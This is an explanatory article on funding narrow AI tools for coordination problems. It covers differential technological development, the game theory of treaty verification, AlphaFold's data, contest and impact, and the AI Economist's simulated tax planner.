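# Targeted programmes to build narrow AI tools for coordination

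## Differential development, narrow AI and coordination tools

A coordination tool helps people, companies or states to reach, check or keep an agreement, or to choose rules that serve them jointly. Examples include a sensor network that monitors for banned weapons tests and a program that forecasts world events well enough for rivals to plan around the same forecast. Some researchers and funders want to speed up the development of AI coordination tools through programmes that each target a particular tool, so that the tools arrive before the dangers they would help to manage. They often cite the precedent of AlphaFold, the system with which the AI company DeepMind largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape.

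These programmes aim to build narrow AI, meaning systems that perform well on one kind of task and have little ability outside it. General capability, by contrast, carries over to many tasks, as in the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Supporters hope to get the protective tools without speeding up the development of AI's other abilities.

### Which technology comes first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Nielsen (2024) points out that this predates Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to which people often trace the idea. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, Bostrom argued, bans can't reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating destructive nanobot could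 end humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics as early as possible and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

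Some technologies help both attackers and defenders, and Bostrom counted most of these as neutral. The timing of their deployment can still matter. AI that finds software flaws, for example, is useful to both sides, and according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a key question in such cases is how far defenders can deploy their applications before harmful uses spread.

Bostrom also listed information technology and surveillance as worth promoting, partly because they make regulation easier to enforce. He included superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because he thought that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it would help against many other risks. Its inclusion does not fit well with how people now use the principle. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make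 AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, are clearly interested in advancing safety methods ahead of capability.

Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into something closer to a procedure. They treat technologies as a portfolio, look for cases where one lowers the risk from another, and ask whether anyone can change their relative timing. Protective technologies come in three kinds, which co-author Sandberg illustrates in his own chapter. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as coded locks did to nuclear weapons from the 1960s. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky one, as seat belts do. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

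Sandberg counts trustworthy methods of verification as safety technologies, so treaty monitoring fits the scheme well. Better auction rules or a tax schedule fit less easily. In the post announcing their paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the 2022 team saw some merit in defining technology to include "methods, techniques and institution design principles". Most of the cases here count as technology only under that wider definition.

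Differential development requires people to foresee which technologies will help and which will harm, and to change when those technologies are developed. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and the peer-reviewed version of their paper, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps that conclusion. As an example of failed foresight, Sandberg recalls that Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, which American engineers translated and used for the stealth bomber. As a success, he cites solar power, where years of support succeeded and the price of panels fell by about 20% with each doubling of the volume shipped. He expects the approach to work best where the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to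 predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, which is one reason to look for narrow AI tools.

One reason to speed up protective technologies rather than slow down dangerous ones is that a single willing funder can start the work, whereas a ban needs nearly everyone's cooperation. Def/acc, or d/acc in the variant that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, restated in *d/acc* (2025), is the view that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power rather than concentrate it. Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism from AI safety researchers that, if human-level AI is perhaps three years away, defences alone will not have time to mature and governments must also slow the dangerous work. In response, he discussed liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a capability to cut the world's available computing power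 by 90–99% for a year or two. One version would require weekly signatures from several international bodies for industrial AI chips to keep running. Rival states would have to agree to such a scheme and trust each other to observe it, and coordination tools address that kind of problem.

### A treaty that neither side can trust

In a coordination problem, parties following their own incentives produce an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. For example, two states, A and B, may both be testing a new weapon. Each would rather both stopped than both continued, but would most like to continue while the other stops. The table gives invented scores, with A's score first in each pair and higher scores being better.

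| | B stops | B tests |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A tests | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by testing. If B tests, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by testing. Testing earns A one point more whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both test and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't change the outcome, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

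Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose a monitoring network catches a secret test with probability *p*, and the other state then resumes its own tests at once, so that both end up with 1. Cheating on an honest partner is now worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Cheating is therefore worth less than keeping the agreement once *p* is above one third, so a network that misses more than half of all secret tests can still deter cheating. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, argues for automated verification mainly on the grounds that sometimes every decision-maker would welcome an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it.

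The states still need to trust each other, though less. A state that stops while its partner cheats gets 0 if the network misses the test and 1 if it detects it. That averages *p*, which is less than the 1 it would get by testing too. Each state now does best by doing what its partner does, so A's choice depends on what it expects from B. If A puts the chance that B will stop at *q*, stopping is the better choice when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). With a network that catches half of all secret tests, A must think B is more likely than not to stop. With one that catches 80%, any chance above one in eight is enough.

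Here forecasting can help. If both governments trust the same forecaster, and it predicts that both will probably comply, each has a reason to do so. Forethought argues more generally that AI forecasters with strong track records could align different parties' expectations. In the original table, a forecast of B's conduct doesn't help A, because testing is A's better choice whatever B does. A forecast about the stakes could help even there. If both states came to believe that a secret lead would last only a few months and was worth 2 instead of 4, each would do best to stop if the other did.

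Mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result, can be used to set the terms of the agreement. Suppose each state deposits a bond worth 2 points with a neutral party and loses it if the network catches a test. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth 4 − 5*p*, and it stops being worthwhile once *p* is above one fifth instead of one third, so a less reliable network can deter it. The rules also affect which states sign. Bostrom noted in 2002 that strategic bargaining can make it infeasible to buy the consent of every reluctant state, even when everybody would gain if everybody joined.

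The calculations so far leave out false alarms. If the network has a 5% chance of raising one in any given year, and any alarm ends the treaty, two honest states have about a 40% chance of losing their agreement within ten years. Before either state signed anything, a simulation could run thousands of such decades under this rule, and thousands more under a rule that sends inspectors first. The hard part is imitating how governments really behave after an alarm, and the simulation's value depends on how well it does this.

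Cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group. Two firms that fix prices have solved a coordination problem at their customers' expense, and Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and hold power over the rest of society.

### How a system learns a task

Most of these tools rely on machine learning, in which a system learns a task from examples or trials instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples are its training data. For a detector of underground weapons tests, they would be old recordings of ground motion, each labelled "earthquake" or "explosion". Training adjusts the system's internal numbers in many small steps to raise or lower a single figure, the objective function, which for the detector could be the share of recordings it labels correctly.

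The choice of objective matters. Suppose one recording in a thousand comes from an explosion and the rest come from earthquakes. A detector that always answers "earthquake" is right 99.9% of the time but is useless to a treaty inspector. The engineers would have to choose an objective that penalises a missed explosion far more heavily than a false alarm. How much more heavily depends on what the treaty's members want, and collecting more recordings would not settle that.

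When there are too few recordings, or none, developers may write a simulator, a program that imitates some part of the world, and let the system practise in it by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved by playing against itself, and Forethought cites it as a case where a clear measure of success allowed rapid automated learning. Go suits this method because its rules are a complete simulator of the game and nobody disputes who has won. A simulator for an arms treaty would have to imitate the two governments, which is harder.

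Developers train a language model on a vast collection of web pages, books and articles to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gains broad ability with language from this one objective. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on thousands to millions of labelled examples, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. They may also use reinforcement learning based on human preferences. People rank the model's answers, a separate model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores become the reward.

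Developers can also improve a general model's results without changing the model, by building a scaffold. A scaffold is software that gives the model prompts, tools and steps for a task. It might fetch documents, ask the model for a draft, check the arithmetic with a calculator and send the draft back for correction.

### Three ways for a tool to be narrow

Developers design a purpose-built model for one task and train it from scratch, and it can do little else. AlphaFold is one example, and the detector of underground explosions would be another. A network trained only on ground-motion data cannot write an email or plan a cyberattack.

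To build a fine-tuned forecaster, developers would take an existing general language model and train it further on thousands of past questions whose answers are now known. *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "vertical models" for models adapted to one field in this way. A scaffolded forecaster would use the same general model without further training. Software would have the model search the news, set out the arguments on each side and give several separate probabilities, and would then average them.

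Fine-tuned and scaffolded tools have narrow uses, but the language models inside them keep most of their general abilities. Anyone who bypasses the software around a forecasting tool, for example, has a general system. This bears on whether developers can speed up protective tools alone, and the evidence is least settled for fine-tuning. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks but in most cases does not significantly raise general capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after initial training, including refining models for specific tasks. Both findings may be true. A modest round of training on forecasting questions could leave a model's other abilities roughly unchanged, while a much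 larger effort, or a new training method that other developers copy, might raise general capability.

Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make a given scaffold obsolete, but argues that the investment can still be worthwhile if the boost comes at a critical time. However, a tool that gets most of its skill from the underlying model will also get most of its improvement from better models, which gives its supporters a stake in general AI progress.

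Every case, from tax policy to treaty monitoring, raises two questions. The first is whether there are enough examples or a faithful enough simulator to learn from, and a measurable objective that matches what people want. The second is whether developers can build the tool without advancing general capability. The answers are likely to be linked, because a field with plentiful data and a clear objective can support a purpose-built model, and where those are missing the easiest substitute is the broad knowledge of a language model.

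## AlphaFold: what a focused programme needed and what it changed

Protein structure prediction had plentiful data and a clear objective. DeepMind built AlphaFold in a few years, but it relied on data and tests that others had been assembling for decades.

### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape takes laboratory work. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Experiments have revealed the structures of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

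Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence had been an open problem for about 50 years. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal explained why brute force would not work. Even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and a chain that tried 10¹³ of them every second would take longer than the age of the universe to try them all. Yet most simple proteins fold within seconds.

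Some scientists want to know how proteins fold, while others just need a method that gives the right shape, such as AlphaFold. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) point out in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that solving the prediction problem does not explain the folding process. They compare the result to a powerful new laboratory technique.

### Fifty years of public data

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of structures determined by experiment. The archive began in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a review of its holdings, and centres in the United States, Europe and Japan now run it jointly. The US government has supported it continuously since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*. The National Science Foundation, the National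 Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy have funded the US centre for more than 25 years, and in early 2024 they renewed the funding for another five years.

Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank to publish papers about them. At least 60,000 structural biologists have contributed, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. The archive held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind used it, all in a common format and free to download. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper on the European part of the archive, gives an estimate of around $19 billion for reproducing its contents.

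Nobody set up the archive to train AI. A funder who wants an AlphaFold for a field without such an archive would first have to pay for the data, and might wait a long time for it.

### A contest with hidden answers

A prediction method can look more accurate than it is when tested on proteins whose structures its designers have already seen. To prevent this, John Moult and other computational biologists started a contest in 1994 called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or are about to, but have not made public. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which assessors compare with the experimental results.

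*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the main score, GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and compare the positions of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of their true position, then within 2, 4 and 8, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. A prediction with percentages of 60, 80, 90 and 100 would score 82.5.

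Roughly, a score of 70 means the overall shape is right, and 90 means the atomic details are right too. CASP's assessors had long treated 90 as matching experimental accuracy, although Bouatta and colleagues put the threshold above 95.

On the contest's hardest proteins, those with no detectable resemblance to any known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold2, a complete redesign, reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold2's median score across all proteins that year was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) also reports its error as a distance, with a median of 0.96 ångströms over the best-fitting 95% of each chain, against 2.8 for the next best method.

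*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an account by contest participants, records how one assessor, Nick Grishin, reacted to AlphaFold2's large lead: "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The hidden answers made cheating hard. Moult concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains, a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. AlphaFold2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 targets, and three of those were parts of larger assemblies of several chains.

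Jumper and colleagues then ran a larger test on structures that other laboratories had published after the cut-off for AlphaFold2's training data. For 3,144 chains without a close match in that data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, about the width of an atom. This was worse than in the contest, partly because the test used whole chains instead of their separate compact units.

### How AlphaFold2 predicts a shape

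AlphaFold2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to the protein whose structure it is predicting. Many species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, because the pair still has to fit together. So if two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

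The system also uses the known structures of similar proteins as templates, where any exist, but it performs nearly as well without them. It depends much more on the related sequences, and its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30.

A neural network then builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, recording their inferred spatial relation. It repeatedly updates this table and the set of sequences together. Some updates work on three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network turns the table into atom positions, and the system feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists can see which parts to trust.

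DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly to minimise the distance between the predicted and true positions of atoms, using structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. An earlier version predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and DeepMind added the more confident predictions to the training data, which improved accuracy considerably. Training one version took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, and the complete system needed several versions.

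AlphaFold2 is a narrow system, but its designers borrowed from general AI. Its attention mechanism, which weights parts of the input by their relevance to each other, came from research on machine translation.

### Why this problem suited AI

Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he listed three features of a problem suited to AI. It should have a massive combinatorial search space, meaning that the possible answers are combinations of many parts and are far too numerous to check one by one. It should also have a clear objective function, and a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

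Go meets all three conditions because it has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, an undisputed winner and a perfect simulator. Protein folding meets them too. Hassabis estimated that a typical protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far more than Levinthal's figure for a small protein. The objective is to minimise the distance from the true structure, and the Protein Data Bank provides the data.

Bouatta and colleagues had discussed nearly the same three features in 2021, and thought that proteins were a weaker fit on data. About 175,000 structures are very few beside the number of possible shapes. The method worked because evolution has produced only a small part of that range, and the known structures happened to cover that part well enough. Bouatta and colleagues doubted whether the approach would carry over to RNA, a related kind of molecule. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how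 varied the cases are, and the number of examples that sufficed for proteins is a poor guide to how many a model of government behaviour would need.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, starts from what a funder would have to supply. It studied AlphaFold and several other scientific models and found three common inputs:

- large, standardised, high-quality datasets
- people with deep knowledge of both AI and the scientific field
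- substantial computing power.

The Institute treats the datasets as the main requirement. Expertise mattered too. John Jumper, who shared the prize with Hassabis, has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. Computing costs vary widely. The Institute estimates about $10,000 for training GenCast, a weather model, and about $10 million for the final training run of Evo 2, a model of DNA. It also recommends following a new dataset with a prize contest, like CASP for proteins. It accepts that general models may one day overtake specialised ones, but argues that the datasets would be useful to both.

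The Institute drew its list from models that worked. The list shows what those projects had in common, but not how many others had good data, the right people and enough computing power and still failed.

### What changed after the release

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all of those known. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* describes how the predictions also appeared in databases biologists already consulted, so they did not have to learn a new system to use them. Hassabis counted more than two million users in 190 countries by the end of 2024.

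The economists Hill and Stein tried to measure how AlphaFold affected science. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, but its design is unusually clean because the predictions arrived suddenly and it is clear which task they automate.

AlphaFold's predictions had not replaced laboratory work by early 2024. Until at least then, researchers kept adding experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank at about the same rate. One reason may be that structural biologists prefer the work they trained for. Another is that predictions still contain errors and usually show a protein in its default state, while an experiment can show its shape when attached to a particular drug.

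Many laboratories used AlphaFold to speed up their experiments. The most common way to find a protein's shape is to fire X-rays at a crystal of it and work backwards from the resulting pattern, which is easier with a similar structure as a starting point. Among X-ray studies of proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the share that used such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold, from just under half.

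To measure AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein compared two groups of proteins. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. For the other 92%, the prediction was new information. If AlphaFold helped research, papers on the second group should have increased relative to papers on the first after 2021. Hill and Stein excluded papers that only reported a structure.

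Research on the solved and previously unsolved proteins followed similar trends between 2017 and 2020. After the release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the gap had grown to 35–40%. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to an unrelated change. When Hill and Stein used the broadest definition of a solved protein, which counted distant relatives, the estimates fell to 7–17% but remained statistically significant.

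These figures are all relative. The number of papers recorded per protein fell in both groups after 2021, by about 39% for the solved proteins and 23–29% for the others, probably because the database's curators take time to add recent work. The study is good evidence that scientists turned towards neglected proteins, but not that protein research as a whole grew by a quarter.

Many people had expected AlphaFold to speed up the search for drugs. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so Hill and Stein counted published laboratory tests of whether candidate molecules bind to each protein. They found no significant change in testing on the newly predicted proteins. They estimated an increase of about 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the effect could still be as large as the average one on basic research. The count also leaves out the many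 tests that drug companies keep private.

Hill and Stein offer a tentative explanation. Before a company tests molecules against a protein, biologists have to establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Scientists knew little about most of the proteins whose structures were newly predicted, and a structure alone doesn't establish either. Basic research on these proteins is now increasing, so work on drugs may follow. Hill goes further in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), an article from his business school. He thinks drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would have no meaningful effect on its pace.

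A second study, from the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, used citations to measure AlphaFold2's reach. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) links about 550,000 publications and almost two million researchers to AlphaFold2, directly or through chains of citations. The publication count is approximate, because the body of the report gives a higher total, with about 41,000 papers citing AlphaFold2's core papers directly and 640,000 further along the chain. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone used the tool.

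Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline group. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat if laboratories that were already productive adopted AlphaFold2 sooner, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out. Their results on medical uses were mixed. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold2, but the researchers who adopted it saw no such increase in clinical citations across their work.

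### Four tests for a narrow tool

AlphaFold's record suggests four tests for anyone who proposes a similar effort on a coordination problem:

1. There is enough data, or a faithful enough simulator, to learn from.
2. A computer can calculate the objective, and the objective matches what people want.
3. An independent party can test the tool on cases it has not seen.
4. Users exist who will act on the output.

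One success can't prove that all four are indispensable, but each had a visible part in AlphaFold's story.

The tests on data and objectives come from Hassabis. His remaining criterion, a massive search space, is a reason to use AI, since a computer can check every answer to a small problem without it, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a project will succeed. Protein data had the advantage that proteins don't change shape when someone publishes a prediction, whereas taxpayers and governments change their behaviour in response to new rules, so records of how they acted under the old ones may be misleading.

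The objective must also match what people want. For proteins the match was close, because biologists wanted to know where the atoms were and training rewarded the system for putting them in the right place. It was incomplete because many proteins take several shapes rather than one typical shape, which is one reason laboratories still run experiments. The parties to a tax reform or a treaty, by contrast, often disagree about the goal itself, so a system can score well on a number that some of them reject.

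Hassabis's three criteria do not include independent testing, though he gave CASP a prominent place in his lecture. For 26 years before AlphaFold2 succeeded, researchers could see from the contest's results how far they were from a solution. The contest then gave outsiders strong evidence of AlphaFold2's success, so they did not have to take DeepMind's word for it.

Hassabis doesn't list users either, but he was describing problems that AI can solve, and the demand for protein structures was obvious. Biologists had wanted them for half a century, and he mentions that predictions had to be accurate to within the width of an atom to be useful. They could put a prediction straight into an existing laboratory method and check it by experiment. Where the next step depended on other knowledge, as in drug development, nearly solving the prediction problem has so far made no detectable difference.

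Coordination tools face a harder version of this test, because the people who must act on the output may lose by doing so. In the earlier test-ban example, monitoring deterred cheating only because the other state would respond to a violation. Even a network that detects every test would not deter cheating if that government distrusted the sensors or preferred not to accuse its partner.

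## The AI Economist: tax schedules learned in a simulated economy

Tax policy has no dataset equivalent to the Protein Data Bank. A government can't rerun a decade with different tax rates, and its old records can mislead because taxpayers adapt to new rules, a problem economists call the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas, who described it in the 1970s. For *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce and Harvard University instead built a small simulated economy in which workers learn to earn money while a government learns to tax them.

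Taxation is an unusual coordination problem because a redistributive tax usually leaves the highest earners with less than they would have without it. Choosing a tax schedule therefore also means deciding who gains and who loses. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of research that uses AI to design social and economic rules, discusses taxation together with shared resources such as fisheries, where everyone can gain from a limit on fishing and a planner can use incentives and penalties to discourage overfishing.

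### A world of wood, stone and houses

The world is a small grid, partly divided by water, in which wood and stone appear at random on certain squares. Four agents, each a program that stands in for one worker, move around the grid. An agent can collect wood and stone, offer to buy or sell them for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. The house stays on the map as an obstacle, and the builder receives coins from outside the simulation. The number of coins depends on the agent's fixed building skill. In the 2020 runs the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The researchers divide each 1,000-step run into ten tax years.

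Each agent tries to raise a number called its utility, which goes up with the coins it holds and down with the work it has done:

*u* = (*C*^(1 − *η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) − *L*

Here *C* is the agent's coins, *L* is its total labour so far, and *η* controls how quickly extra money loses its value. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a preprint on a revised version of the model, uses an *η* of 0.23, so an extra coin is worth about 41% less to an agent with 100 coins than to one with 10. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, and each step or gathered unit takes 0.21.

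These numbers determine when a tax stops an agent from working. For an agent with 100 coins, a house that pays 10 more adds about 3.4 to utility, which is more than the 2.1 lost by building it. If the tax on those 10 coins is 60%, the agent keeps 4 and later gets back 1.5 as its quarter of the revenue. That adds only about 1.9 to utility, so the agent is better off not building. Higher taxes therefore raise more revenue to share out from each house, but agents build fewer houses.

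Agents with low building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and agents with high skill learned to buy materials and build, though nobody programmed these roles. Zheng and colleagues count this as evidence that the simulation behaves like an economy, but the evidence is fairly weak because most models with unequal skills and a market would produce some specialisation.

### The planner and its tax brackets

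The government in the simulation is another program, the planner, which sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The researchers copied the brackets from the 2018 US federal income tax and rescaled them so that one coin stands for $1,000. The rates are marginal, so each applies only to the part of an income inside its bracket. Under the US rates, an agent with an income of 50 coins would pay 10% on the first 9.7, 12% on the next 29.8 and 22% on the remaining 10.5, about 6.9 coins in all. At the end of each tax year the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents, so low earners get back more than they paid.

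In the revised model, the planner sets one tax schedule for all agents, choosing a rate from 0 to 100% in steps of five points for each of seven brackets. That gives 21 options per bracket and about 1.8 billion possible schedules. Hassabis looked for a large search space like this in problems suited to AI. Much like real tax authorities, the planner can observe agents' incomes, holdings and trades, but not how skilled they are or how hard they worked.

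### Training on two levels

Reinforcement learning trains the agents and the planner at the same time. In the inner loop, the agents try out actions and shift towards those that raise their utility under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner tries out tax rates and shifts towards those that raise its objective, given how the agents respond. If the agents had fixed habits, the training would not account for how people change their behaviour in response to a tax.

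Learning is unstable in the AI Economist because every change in the tax rates changes what the agents should do, and every change in the agents' behaviour changes which rates look good. A sound schedule can score badly because the agents haven't yet adapted to it. AlphaGo, by contrast, had a fixed reward, since the rules for winning at Go don't change.

The problem is worst early in training. An untrained planner sets tax rates at random, some of them close to 100%, while an untrained agent wanders about, losing utility with every action and building very little. If work only lowers its utility, the agent learns to do nothing. The planner then has no income to tax and gets no useful signal about which rates are better.

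Zheng and colleagues deal with this by staging the training so that the agents are competent before the planner begins to learn:

1. The agents practise without taxes, while the cost of labour rises gradually to its full value.
2. Taxes begin, with a cap on the marginal rate that rises from 10% to 100%.
3. For a while the training objective rewards the planner for setting highly random rates, a technique called entropy regularisation, so that the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
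4. The researchers reduce that reward, and the planner starts to optimise the rates while the agents keep adapting.

In the revised model, the planner starts optimising after roughly 30 million steps of taxed play, out of a billion. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) found, in the peer-reviewed version of *The AI Economist*, that the planner fails to improve if it starts too early. Even with this delay, its score swings widely at first.

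Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor solution without any sign that something is wrong. Zheng and colleagues partly address this by showing that repeated runs in the same world, from different random starts, reached similar schedules. That makes a fluke unlikely, but all the runs could still have missed a better schedule.

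The AI Economist is a strictly purpose-built system. It contains no language model, its networks are small, and the 2021 settings list 15 ordinary processors for training. Work on it adds little to general AI beyond a training method that others could reuse.

### Equality times productivity

The planner needs a single number to raise. Zheng and colleagues mainly used the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total income of all the agents. For *N* agents, equality is

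1 − Gini × *N* / (*N* − 1)

The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times their total income. Its highest possible value is (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the extra factor of *N*/(*N* − 1) ensures that equality is 0 when one person has everything and 1 when everyone has the same.

Suppose four people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 140. The total is 200 and the gaps between the six pairs add up to 400, so the Gini index is 400/(4 × 200), or 0.5. Equality is 1 − 0.5 × 4/3, or 0.333, and multiplying it by the total gives a score of 66.7. Now suppose a tax changes their incomes after redistribution to 30, 35, 40 and 75. The total falls by 10% to 180 because some people work less, but the gaps add up to only 140. The Gini index is now 0.194 and equality is 0.741, so the score doubles to 133.3 despite the lower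 total income.

Rearranged for four people, the formula gives a score equal to twice the lowest income, plus four thirds of the second lowest, plus two thirds of the third lowest. The highest income adds nothing. Suppose a tax lowered the top income in the first example from 140 to 40 coins, passed 10 of the lost coins to the poorest person and wasted the other 90. Total income would fall from 200 to 110, but the score would rise from 66.7 to 86.7.

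This measure counts only coins. If agents worked longer hours for the same income, the score would stay the same, although each agent's utility would fall. The researchers also trained planners on a second objective that includes labour by summing the agents' utilities, with more weight on those with lower incomes.

### The Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with an economy without taxes, with the US federal schedule, and with the formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001, which they describe as the most prominent solution in optimal tax theory. It gives the best marginal rate at an income *z*:

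*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *α*(*z*) × *e*(*z*))

*G*(*z*) is the value that society places on an extra coin for people who earn more than *z*, scaled so that the average across everyone is 1. It is low at high incomes if the government cares mostly about the poor. *α*(*z*) is large when many people earn about *z* and few earn more. *e*(*z*) is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by 1%.

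Raising the rate at *z* takes money from everyone who earns more than *z*, and this is worth more to society when *G* is low. It also discourages people who earn about *z* from earning more, which matters more when there are many of them and they respond strongly. If *G* is 0.25 and *α* is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 30%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 11%. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on the estimate of elasticity, which economists find hard to measure. The formula also assumes a single period of earning, in which one person's response to a tax has no effect on anyone else's income.

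### What the trained planner achieved

The AI Economist first tests its two-level method on a case where theory already gives the answer. In a one-step economy, 100 agents with different hourly wages each decide once how many hours to work. The cost of effort gives everyone an elasticity of about 0.4, and there is no trade, so the assumptions behind Saez's tax formula hold. The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. No taxes and the US schedule both did much worse.

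The best tax schedule for the grid world is unknown, so the researchers could only compare the planner's schedule with others. In the 2020 runs, the planner scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than the Saez formula, which was the next best. Under the planner, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than with no taxes.

Later versions tested the Saez formula more fairly. In 2020 the researchers had estimated the elasticity it uses from the agents' recent incomes and tax rates. For the revised model they tried many values and used whichever made the formula perform best. They also reported results for ten agents and for the second objective.

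| Paper | Agents | Objective | Gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 | equality × productivity | over 12% |
| 2022 | 10 | equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 4 | weighted utilities | over 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | weighted utilities | over 2% |

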